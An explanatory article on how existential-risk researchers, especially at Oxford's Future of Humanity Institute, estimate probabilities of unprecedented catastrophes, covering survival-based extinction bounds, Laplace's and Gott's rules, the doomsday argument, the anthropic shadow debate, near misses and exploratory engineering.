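# Forecasting the risks of transformative technologies when evidence is thin: the methods of the Future of Humanity Institute and its successors

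## The problem, and the institutes that took it on

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end human history or permanently ruin its prospects, and of what people might do to prevent them. It became an academic subject in the early 2000s, and much of the early work came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Part of the field is ethics, and another large part is forecasting how likely it is that an engineered virus, a nuclear war or a machine far more intelligent than its makers will destroy civilisation. No such catastrophe has happened, and some of the technologies do not exist, but researchers have still estimated probabilities, using evidence that ranges from the fossil record to forecasting tournaments.

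An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gave the term this sense, applying it to any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, a war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation later recovered, but a permanent world tyranny might count even if nobody died.

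A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover. In a 2008 book they edited on such risks, Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by the risk researcher Seth Baum. The 1918 influenza killed some 50 million people, well above that threshold, so there is a precedent for global catastrophes but none for existential ones.

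A transformative technology is one that could change the human condition as deeply as agriculture or industry did. Advanced artificial intelligence is the usual example today. In 2002, molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, was at least as strong a candidate.

### Why ordinary risk assessment fails

Risk analysts generally define risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. An insurer pricing flood cover for a town can get both from records, by dividing the number of floods by the number of years and looking up what the damage cost. Computer models extend this method to events rarer than any on record, because a modeller who understands how storms form can simulate thousands of years of weather. Peter Taylor, who worked at both the insurance market Lloyd's and FHI, spoke about such models at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford in 2008. According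 to the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), he held that they had made many extreme risks manageable but would fall short for emerging ones such as threats from biotechnology.

Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from the record of past ones, because small impacts are common enough to count and large ones leave craters. Bostrom cited an estimate that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which makes the chance of a hit in any given century about 1 in 5,000. An asteroid would probably have to be 3 to 10 km across to cause human extinction, so the chance of extinction is lower still.

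Nobody can do the same calculation for a weapon that no one has built. Bostrom wanted to know, for instance, how much harder it is to design a worldwide defence against self-replicating nanobots than to design one nanobot that survives in the wild. The answer depends on engineering that has not happened. Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and car crashes through long and painful trial and error, but they cannot learn to handle extinction that way because nobody would survive the first one. At the 2008 conference, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued that rare catastrophes in general lack the visible early warnings that push politicians to act on pollution or overfishing.

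Extinction forecasts are also hard to score. Forecasters are normally judged by comparing their predictions with what happened, but if a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody is left to make the comparison. Bostrom observed that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect, and Baum raised the same question about insurance against it. Anyone who predicts extinction can therefore only ever be seen to be wrong. This isn't evidence that the prediction is right, but it removes the usual way of checking.

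### Probability without a record

Insurers use probability to mean a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. A subjective probability is a degree of belief stated as a number, and it can apply to an event with no earlier cases.

Bostrom illustrated the difference with the first atomic bomb test. Some people at the time worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, and in that sense the chance was always zero. Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide did not know that. In his view, decisions must rest on the best subjective estimate available at the time.

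Such estimates can differ widely. Bostrom repeated two reports from the Cold War. President Kennedy is said to have at one point put the chance of nuclear war "somewhere between one out of three and even", while the mathematician John von Neumann supposedly thought a war that killed everyone was absolutely certain. Degrees of belief need some check if they are to reflect more than a forecaster's mood.

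One discipline is Bayes' rule, which fixes how a belief should change when evidence arrives. The starting point is the prior, the probability given to a claim before a particular piece of evidence is taken into account. For a claim H and evidence E the rule is:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose 1 in 100 proposals for a certain kind of laboratory experiment is dangerous. A review panel flags 90% of the dangerous proposals and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. The chance that a flagged proposal is dangerous is then about 15%. Out of 2,000 proposals, 20 are dangerous and the panel flags 18 of them. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 safe ones, so 18 of the 117 flagged proposals are dangerous.

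If the prior is 1 in 1,000 instead, the same flag from the same panel yields a probability of less than 2%. Where evidence is thin, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. People who disagree tenfold about the prior still disagree almost ninefold after seeing this flag, which is fairly good evidence by the standards of the field.

Forecasters like to take their priors from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in a comparable set of cases. When the question is whether a new technology will end the human species, it is not obvious which cases are comparable. A forecaster might look at all earlier technologies, none of which did so, or at all species that ever lived, about 99% of which are extinct by the estimate Bostrom cited.

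People use these probabilities to decide how much effort to put into preventing a catastrophe. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, which would justify a very large effort at prevention. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is a hundred times smaller, at 80,000, even though people would call both chances "tiny" in everyday conversation.

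The other discipline is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A well-calibrated weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on a hundred days will see rain on about twenty of them. An extinction forecaster has no comparable series of outcomes to check her forecasts against, so at best she can show good calibration on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

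### The institutes

Bostrom wrote the 2002 paper while at Yale. The money to pursue its questions came from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest donation in the university's history. A small part of the gift paid for FHI, at first for three years. As the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom looked for clever people willing to work in areas without a clear methodology. One of the first was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede who knew some neuroscience and web design.

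Sandberg (2024) warns that his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is neither unbiased nor complete. By his account, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its first years and spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants were available for that. Three main interests gradually emerged: technologies that could fundamentally change the human condition, global catastrophic and existential risks, and method, or "how to think well about these highly uncertain things".

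The interest in method came from practical needs. A handful of people who were free to study anything had to decide what to leave out, and Sandberg reports that arguments about how to set priorities began early and shaped much of the later work. They also saw it as their job to invent tools that would let others do useful research on a neglected question. The 2008 book had chapters on cognitive bias, on insurance and on how evidence misleads when only survivors can see it. Baum thought its most glaring gap in method was that it didn't cover expert elicitation, the procedures for getting probabilities or dates from people with relevant knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom did, however, survey participants at that year's conference.

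FHI grew to around 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic, with artificial intelligence as its largest concern. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Ough quotes a former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought FHI had suffered greatly for being uncooperative.

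By then other groups were at work. Ó hÉigeartaigh had moved on to become the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which started in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whose donation paid to set it up. The University of Cambridge, in *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, says the centre focuses on the idea that developing technologies might directly threaten the species.

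The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, is a year older than CSER. Baum and Tony Barrett founded it after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for the study of risk. Baum (2015) explained that GCRI uses "global catastrophic risk" for catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what others call existential risk. Because usage varies, two published probabilities may differ simply because they are estimates of different things.

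### Bostrom's 2002 paper

*Existential Risks* set the pattern for much of what these institutes did. Bostrom first classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable; a genocide is local and terminal; the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

He then divided that box according to how humanity would fail. The scheme relies on posthumanity, his word for a future society of beings with much greater physical and mental capacities than ours.

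| Kind of failure | What happens | The scenario Bostrom ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | Exhaustion of resources or ecological destruction |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives in a form that realises very little of what is desirable | One uploaded human mind improves itself and takes over |
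| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value | Evolutionary competition erodes those values |

Within each kind, Bostrom listed scenarios roughly in order of probability and offered the order as a basis for discussion. Parts of the order now look dated. Among the bangs, nanotechnology came first and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, one place below the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. When he started a book on existential risk in 2009, the chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest and became a separate book. Each list also has an entry for "something unforeseen". Among the bangs, he placed it above asteroids and natural disease, so he thought hazards nobody had imagined were more probable than some that scientists had studied for decades.

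*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's classification for setting the bar unnecessarily high, so that it overlooks mass suffering on a planetary scale if humanity survives it. Bostrom did say that an endurable catastrophe may be horrible, and three of his four categories do not require sudden extinction. But he conceded that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without first deciding what is desirable. This is a difficulty for forecasters, because two people could agree on every fact about the future and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

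Bostrom described a direct and an indirect way to estimate the overall probability of avoiding disaster. The direct way is to assign each possible disaster a probability, add these up and subtract the total from one. This is exact only if each figure is the chance that this disaster, and no other, occurs. Three independent hazards of 10% each leave a 72.9% chance of escaping them all, but subtraction gives 70%. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in the guessed probabilities, which must include one for unforeseen disasters.

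The indirect way starts from general features of the world and so needs fewer guesses about future engineering. One such feature is the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life. It implies that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson named this step the Great Filter. Humanity may already have passed it, for example at the origin of life, but if it lies ahead, most civilisations that reach our stage presumably destroy themselves. Bostrom judged that biology left both possibilities open. He concluded that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would make the early steps seem less improbable and a filter ahead of us more likely.

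He also drew on psychology. People take much of their picture of the future from films and novels, where disasters tend to have heroes, so they may underrate the chance of an abrupt and dull extinction. He called this good-story bias and suggested correcting for it by raising the probability of boring scenarios. He could not say how far to raise it, and he described the research on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous.

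He ended by saying that, in his opinion, it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no date for the figure and did not show how he combined the separate considerations to reach it, so a reader cannot recompute it or know when to judge it wrong. He added that even a probability of about 1% would merit very serious attention because of the stakes.

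Bostrom's claim that most of the danger comes from human activity has firmer support. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, but they have no comparable record of surviving the new technologies. He still saw a problem with relying on this record, because if the species had died out, no one would be around to notice.

That record of survival is the oldest evidence researchers have, and the first they tried to correct for that bias. For hazards too new to appear in it, they have built models of accidents and technologies that do not yet exist. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg then asked how far anyone should trust a very small probability when the calculation behind it may contain a mistake. Much of the remaining evidence is human judgement, which researchers first collected through individual estimates and simple surveys, and later through structured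 elicitation and tournaments with rules for discussion and scoring. Forecasts from earlier decades are now old enough to check, and they give some idea of how accurate such judgement is. Meanwhile, institutes and funders have used the resulting numbers to choose what to work on. The dispute over whether uncheckable probabilities should guide decisions continues, and Beard, Rowe and Fox have contributed a review of the methods to it.

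## What humanity's survival so far can show

*Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this fact to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural hazards combined. Their method doesn't require a list of hazards, so the limit also covers any that nobody has discovered.

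### A ceiling on natural risk

Suppose the risk of extinction is the same every year, and call it m. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − m, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years in a row is

(1 − m)^200,000

For small m, this is almost exactly e^(−200,000 × m). If m were 1 in a million, the chance would be about 82%, so our survival would be unsurprising. If m were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about two in a billion.

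To get a bound from this, one has to choose the lowest probability of survival one will accept. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used several cut-offs. Survival has a one in ten chance when m is 2.3 / 200,000 (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10), or about 1 in 87,000 a year. It has a one in a million chance when m is 13.8 / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. They concluded that the true risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000. Counting from an earlier date lowers the bound because the record of survival is longer.

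| Counting from | Length of record | Yearly risk that makes survival a 1 in 10 event | Yearly risk that makes it a 1 in a million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| The first members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

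If the yearly risk were at the cut-off of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. This is different from the chance that the risk really is that high, which also depends on the prior.

At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the cumulative chance of natural extinction would take about 25,000 years to reach 25%. So if Bostrom's figure of at least 25% for existential disaster refers to the next few centuries, almost none of it can come from natural extinction.

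The fossil record gives the bound some independent support. The highest of the mammal extinction rates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared is about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Palaeontologists count 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years by one estimate, which is more often than the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year, but they don't always cause human extinction. People survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out the species, while archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

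The bound covers only risks that have stayed level or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than 0.1% of that time, and humanity's survival before then is no evidence that people can survive with them. Applied to the 80 or so years since 1945, the same calculation rules out only yearly risks above about 3%, which would have left humanity less than a one in ten chance of surviving that long.

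The bound is still useful for mixed hazards, such as a natural disease that spreads further because of air travel. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from such a disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have made that risk at least 14 times higher.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that man-made risks are larger than natural ones, and they give a rough calculation based on Kennedy's odds of nuclear war. If the chance of war was one in three, and one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, then the chance of extinction that year was 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and they admit that this part of their argument relies far more on speculation.

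### Priors for things that have never happened

A forecaster who has no long record still needs a number to start from. An old recipe is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. Ord presented it in a seminar at the Future of Humanity Institute as a way to construct a prior for unprecedented events. If something has happened S times in T trials, the rule gives the chance that it happens in the next trial as

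(S + 1) / (T + 2)

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If we count that as 80 yearly trials with no event, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/82, or about 1.2%, for next year. The rule starts from the assumption that every yearly probability p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A given p would produce 80 years without nuclear use with probability (1 − p)^80, so the record makes high values of p very improbable. The average of p, weighted by (1 − p)^80, is 1/82.

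Laplace's rule gives different estimates depending on what counts as a trial, a defect that Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* tries to fix. The rule puts the chance of extinction in the next 200,000 years at about 50% if we treat humanity's past as 200,000 yearly trials, but at about 33% if we treat it as a single 200,000-year trial.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies another problem: the rule gives an event a 50% chance in the first trial, and so typically overestimates the chance of anything unprecedented. If each year counted as a trial, a new species would have even odds of dying out in its first year. The post recommends a lower starting probability, taken from comparable cases or common sense. For a new technology, it is again difficult to decide which cases are comparable.

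In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how much longer something will last from its age alone. If you observe it at no special moment, you are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime. There is then a 50% chance that you are in the first half, when its future is longer than its past. More generally, the chance that its future is more than Y times as long as its past is 1 / (1 + Y). For a species 200,000 years old, the rule gives a 95% chance that it has between about 5,100 and 7.8 million years left.

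Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argued that both of the usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed, and that the rule should be used only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. An earlier critique, also titled *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives examples of odd results from the rule. The musical *Cats* had run for 6,263 days by the end of November 1999, and the rule gave it a 1 in 20 chance of running for at least another 326 years. The rule also gave the journal *Nature*, in 1993, a 1 in 5 chance of lasting at least 492 more years, while a prior with a built-in time scale cut that chance to less than 3 in 10,000.

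Fossils suggest that a typical human-like species lasts somewhat under a million years, so there is little reason to use Gott's rule for natural extinction. The rule is easier to justify when nobody knows how long similar things last, but the range it gives is then so wide that it is nearly useless for planning.

Gott's rule is a case of the Lindy effect, the tendency for things with longer pasts to have longer futures. *The Lindy effect* (2012), a post on John D. Cook's website, works out a standard version in which lifetimes follow a power law, so the chance of lasting beyond time t falls as 1/t^c. Something that has reached age k has an expected total lifetime of ck / (c − 1). With c = 2, the expected remaining lifetime equals the current age, so a 50-year-old technology would be expected to last another 50 years.

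Ord (2023) showed in *The Lindy Effect* that this pattern can arise even if things don't become sturdier with age. It is enough that the observer doesn't know the hazard rate. Imagine a species whose yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The chance of surviving 50,000 years is below 1% at the higher risk and 95% at the lower. An observer who finds the species alive after that time should be over 99% sure that it has the lower risk, although its risk never changed. Ord compares this to a lump of radioactive material of unknown half-life, which does not get more stable while we watch it.

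Decades without a nuclear war are evidence of the same sort. They are a reason to lower our estimate of the risk, but they don't make the world safer, and Ord showed that the estimate can fall even while the hazard is rising.

### The doomsday argument

Gott assumed that the present is a random moment. The doomsday argument, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, assumes that you are a random human being and gives a much gloomier forecast.

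*What, Precisely, is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* sets it out with simple numbers. Suppose there are two possibilities. Either humanity ends after 200 billion people have lived, or it ends after 200 trillion. Before you consider your own place in history, you give each a probability of one half. You then take into account that you are among the first 200 billion. If humanity ends early, this was certain. If it ends late, only one person in a thousand is born that early. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the early end is

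(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/1000) = 1000/1001

Even someone who initially gave an early end to humanity a probability of 1 in 1,000 would finish at about 50%. Once the prior is set, the calculation uses no facts about weapons, diseases or asteroids.

Many people suspect a trick, and a thought experiment in the same paper encourages that suspicion. A fair coin decides the fate of each of infinitely many civilisations when its population reaches 200 billion. Heads destroys it at once, and tails lets it grow to 200 trillion. Every civilisation contains 200 billion early-born people, so half of all early-born people live in civilisations that are about to end. If you are early-born, your chance of an early end seems to be 50%, the same as before you knew this.

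The main objection is that the argument leaves out the evidence of your own existence. If humanity ends late, a thousand times as many people will exist, and you were a thousand times as likely to be one of them. Your existence therefore multiplies the odds of a late end by 1,000, and your early birth then divides them by 1,000. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) confirms that the two adjustments cancel exactly if you regard yourself as a random choice from all the observers who might exist, a premise philosophers call the self-indication assumption.

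Bostrom replied that the self-indication assumption would also justify conclusions we shouldn't accept. Suppose physicists had two equally well-supported theories, and one of them implied a trillion times as many observers in the universe. The assumption would let a philosopher declare that theory almost certainly true before anyone did an experiment.

In a universe with many civilisations, the coin-toss reasoning defeats the traditional argument, but a version of the argument still applies to the share of civilisations that last a long time. If most did, most observers would be born late in their civilisation's history. We were not, which is evidence that long-lived civilisations are rare. *Universal Doomsday* found that for many reasonable priors the conclusion is only mildly pessimistic.

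So the same birth rank can imply near-certain doom, mild pessimism or no change, depending on the rule used to reason about one's own existence. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule, and until they do, the argument cannot settle a forecast.

### Evidence that only survivors can see

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because evidence can be seen only where observers exist. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* illustrates this with ancestry. Every living human has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to single-celled organisms, although any particular lineage had an extremely low chance of lasting that long. Your own ancestry is therefore not evidence that lineages rarely die out.

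Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, thought that people made the same mistake about cosmic disasters such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a state of lower energy. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not show that such events are extremely rare, because even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in one of the few regions that had escaped.

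They therefore looked for evidence that didn't depend on our survival. For most of the disasters they considered, the other planets provide it. If Mars or Neptune had collapsed into a black hole, people would still be here, and astronomers can tell from the orbits that none of the planets has done so in 4.6 billion years. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because nobody could see it before it arrived.

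For that case they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay strikes at a steady rate, with an average wait of τ, the chance that a region is still intact at time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. With a τ of one billion years, each extra billion years before a planet forms cuts its chance of ever hosting observers by a factor of 2.7.

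Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied a simulated history of planet formation by this factor and calculated the probability that an observer would find a planet that formed as late as ours. It was 5% with a τ of 2.5 billion years and 0.1% with a τ of 1.1 billion years. They concluded that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent identified what he called a fundamental error in their argument. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. If disasters strike at a constant rate after a planet has formed, an early planet and a late one are equally likely to survive their first 4.6 billion years, so the date the Earth formed is not evidence about the rate. Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation works only for a disaster that also stops planets from forming later.

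The extended version of the paper, which credits Kent with spotting loopholes in the first, uses the Earth's late formation only to assess the risk of vacuum decay and relies on other evidence for the other catastrophes it considers. Kent's main objection has much less force against this narrower claim. The paper's bound on risk doesn't apply to engineered microbes, nuclear war or any other hazard that needs a technological civilisation.

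### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the worry to catastrophes that humanity might survive. Suppose, following the paper's example, that a giant volcanic eruption has a probability P = 0.5 of happening in some period, and that humans have a probability Q = 0.1 of surviving it if it does.

Now imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. Eruptions strike 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Nothing happens on the other 500. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, and only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 1 in 11 as the chance of an eruption would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general,

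P(eruption given survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

and the true chance exceeds this by a factor of (1 − P + PQ) / Q. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical frequencies deserve no confidence at all for events that would certainly kill everyone.

The anthropic shadow is the part of history that observers cannot find in their own past because it would have prevented them from existing. For example, geologists will never discover that a 100 km asteroid hit the Earth within the last million years, because no one would have survived to study it. This gap should bias estimates for hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors and whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth, such as impacts and supervolcanoes. It should hardly affect estimates of the chance of a collision with a black hole, which astronomers can base on what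 they know of nearby stars.

*A Pin and a Balloon* accepts that the anthropic shadow is real and estimates that, in most plausible cases, accounting for it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. It also suggests that if we have survived by luck, a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action might be enough to set it off.

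Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether the anthropic shadow biased their bound. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the species' past. If that step comes by chance, the one-in-a-million bound rises in their model by a factor of only about 1.2, however slow the step is on average. The effect is small because, under a high extinction rate, the few lineages that produced scientists would have done so unusually fast, and those scientists would find that their species had a short past, whereas ours is long.

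The bound fails if the step always takes close to 200,000 years, because every observer would then find a long past, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought such a fixed duration implausible and cited archaeological evidence. Modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there is evidence of artwork and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago.

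### The case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that no correction was ever needed. Thomas accepts the arithmetic about the planets, which works out what survivors will see when P is known, but thinks that forecasters need to do the reverse and infer P from the record.

Her evidence is the number of past eruptions and the fact that life survived throughout. Suppose the record shows ten eruptions in 110 periods, and the chance of surviving each eruption is again 0.1. The observed frequency is 1 in 11, which the shadow correction would raise to 1 in 2.

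If we take survival for granted, the ten eruptions favour the corrected figure of 1/2 over 1/11 by a factor of roughly 800,000, because survivors would expect about ten eruptions if P were 1/2 and only about one if P were 1/11. But survival through 110 periods is far more probable if eruptions are rare, and this favours 1/11 by a factor of about 3 × 10^24. Together, the evidence favours the plain frequency of 1/11 by a factor of more than 10^18.

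Thomas argues that believers in the shadow use the first of these factors and forget the second. Because of the second, he also rejects the claim that history provides no evidence about events that would kill everyone. A long past without any such events is good evidence that they are rare, just as a thousand tails in a row is good evidence that a coin seldom lands heads.

The anthropic shadow is usually compared to a fishing net with six-inch holes, whose catch is no evidence about smaller fish. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the fact that people are here to study the record is evidence about how dangerous the past was.

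Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on a Mars with no risk of extinction and studies the Earth from there. Jill could have found the Earth dead, so she can obviously treat its long survival as evidence of low risk. Jack, on Earth, knows all the same facts, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change what they conclude about the risk from volcanoes.

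If he is right, the correction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested was unnecessary. They assumed that humans would survive long enough to become observers and asked what the rest of the record added. On his view, that survival is also evidence, and including it in the calculation restores the original bounds. The same reasoning would let Tegmark and Bostrom directly use the survival of our region since the Big Bang, which would put τ above 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, a tighter limit than their 2.5 billion.

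Thomas acknowledges that the argument depends on a disputed premise. He thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, when they know who they are. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument instead matches them at an imaginary earlier stage, before learning which person she is, and will treat the number of observers as evidence about eruptions. Thomas thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about coins required a theory of that earlier stage. His result also needs a long record, because the observed frequency over a single period, as in the 2010 example, is a poor guide with or without a shadow.

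*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had also argued against the correction, though its author expressed extreme uncertainty. Some of the discussion since then has been about what to call the remaining puzzles. Trammell, an economist, found one two-planet example interesting but did not think "anthropic shadow" was the right description of it. Thomas has the stronger case on the main question, because his calculation uses all the evidence in the model, including some that the shadow correction leaves out. The correction matters little in practice for the natural extinction bound anyway, since it changes the bound by less than a factor of two unless observers need a nearly fixed and very long time to appear.

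### Near misses

The record for man-made hazards is only decades long, but it includes events that could have become catastrophes. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, has promoted a method he calls counterfactual analysis. The analyst asks how each past event could have turned out worse and estimates the probabilities of the worse outcomes. If three crises since 1945 each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the expected number of wars is 0.3, or about 0.4% a year over 80 years, even though the actual number is zero.

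The 10% is a judgement, and a run of near misses is a reason to revise it. *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two hypotheses about 20 near-miss years in which no catastrophe followed. The chance of getting through all 20 would be about one in a million if each year had carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, and 36% if each had carried a 5% chance. Survival is therefore about 375,000 times more likely under the lower figure, which suggests that the near misses probably did not come very close to catastrophe.

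More near misses still tend to raise the overall estimate, because they show that dangerous years are common. The increase can be calculated by applying Laplace's rule twice, once to how often near misses occur and once to how often they turn into disasters. After 80 years without a war, this puts the chance of war next year at 0.6% if there were no near misses, 1.0% if there were three, and 1.2% if there were twenty. On these assumptions, counting near misses can only about double the estimate.

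An analyst can learn more from the details of a near miss. If only one officer's disobedience prevented a launch, the chance of war that day was much higher than if four separate safeguards had worked as designed. To estimate that chance, she needs a model of the steps that lead from a false alarm to a war.

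## Models of technologies and accidents that have not happened yet

An analyst who models a false alarm can at least study the radars, rules and people involved, but forecasters of a technology that doesn't exist yet must first ask whether anyone could build it.

### What physics permits

The engineer Eric Drexler, who made molecular nanotechnology famous in the 1980s and later worked at FHI, promoted an approach he called exploratory engineering. An engineer uses only well-established physics to design a device that nobody can build yet and calculate how it would perform. She allows wide safety margins and prefers a crude design she can analyse to a clever one she can't. If her calculation is right, it puts a lower bound on what future technology could do, since later engineers with better tools should manage at least as much.

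Space flight shows what such a calculation leaves open. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that relates the speed a rocket can reach, v, to the speed of its exhaust, u, and to its mass with fuel (M) and without (m):

v = u × ln(M / m)

Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km per second. Getting into orbit takes about 9.4 km per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. The rocket equation implies that the fuelled rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but breaks no law of physics. Nobody could have used the equation to work out that the first satellite would go up in 1957, because the date depended on money, politics and many smaller inventions.

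The bound also can't rule out a technology, since failing to find a workable design doesn't prove that none exists. Nor does it give a probability of disaster. An exploratory engineer might show that both Bostrom's nanobot weapon and the defence against it are possible, and still not know which would come first.

Designs that nobody can build are hard to refute. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) tried to guard against this with the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who proposes a theoretical technology should list its untested assumptions and design experiments to test them. Szabo called this a "falsifiable design" and thought nobody should base an important decision on a proposal that lacked one.

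### The brain emulation roadmap

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Bostrom's 2002 list of scenarios included a takeover by such an uploaded mind. FHI held a workshop on the technology in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a roadmap. They thought emulation was easier to forecast than artificial intelligence because it had a well-defined goal, while nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was.

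The forecast depends on how much detail the model needs. A programmer who emulates an old computer copies its logic operations and can ignore the electric currents underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain also has a level, somewhere between atoms and the whole organ, below which the details don't matter. They called this scale separation and accepted that emulation would be infeasible without it.

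"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, workshop participants mostly thought that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

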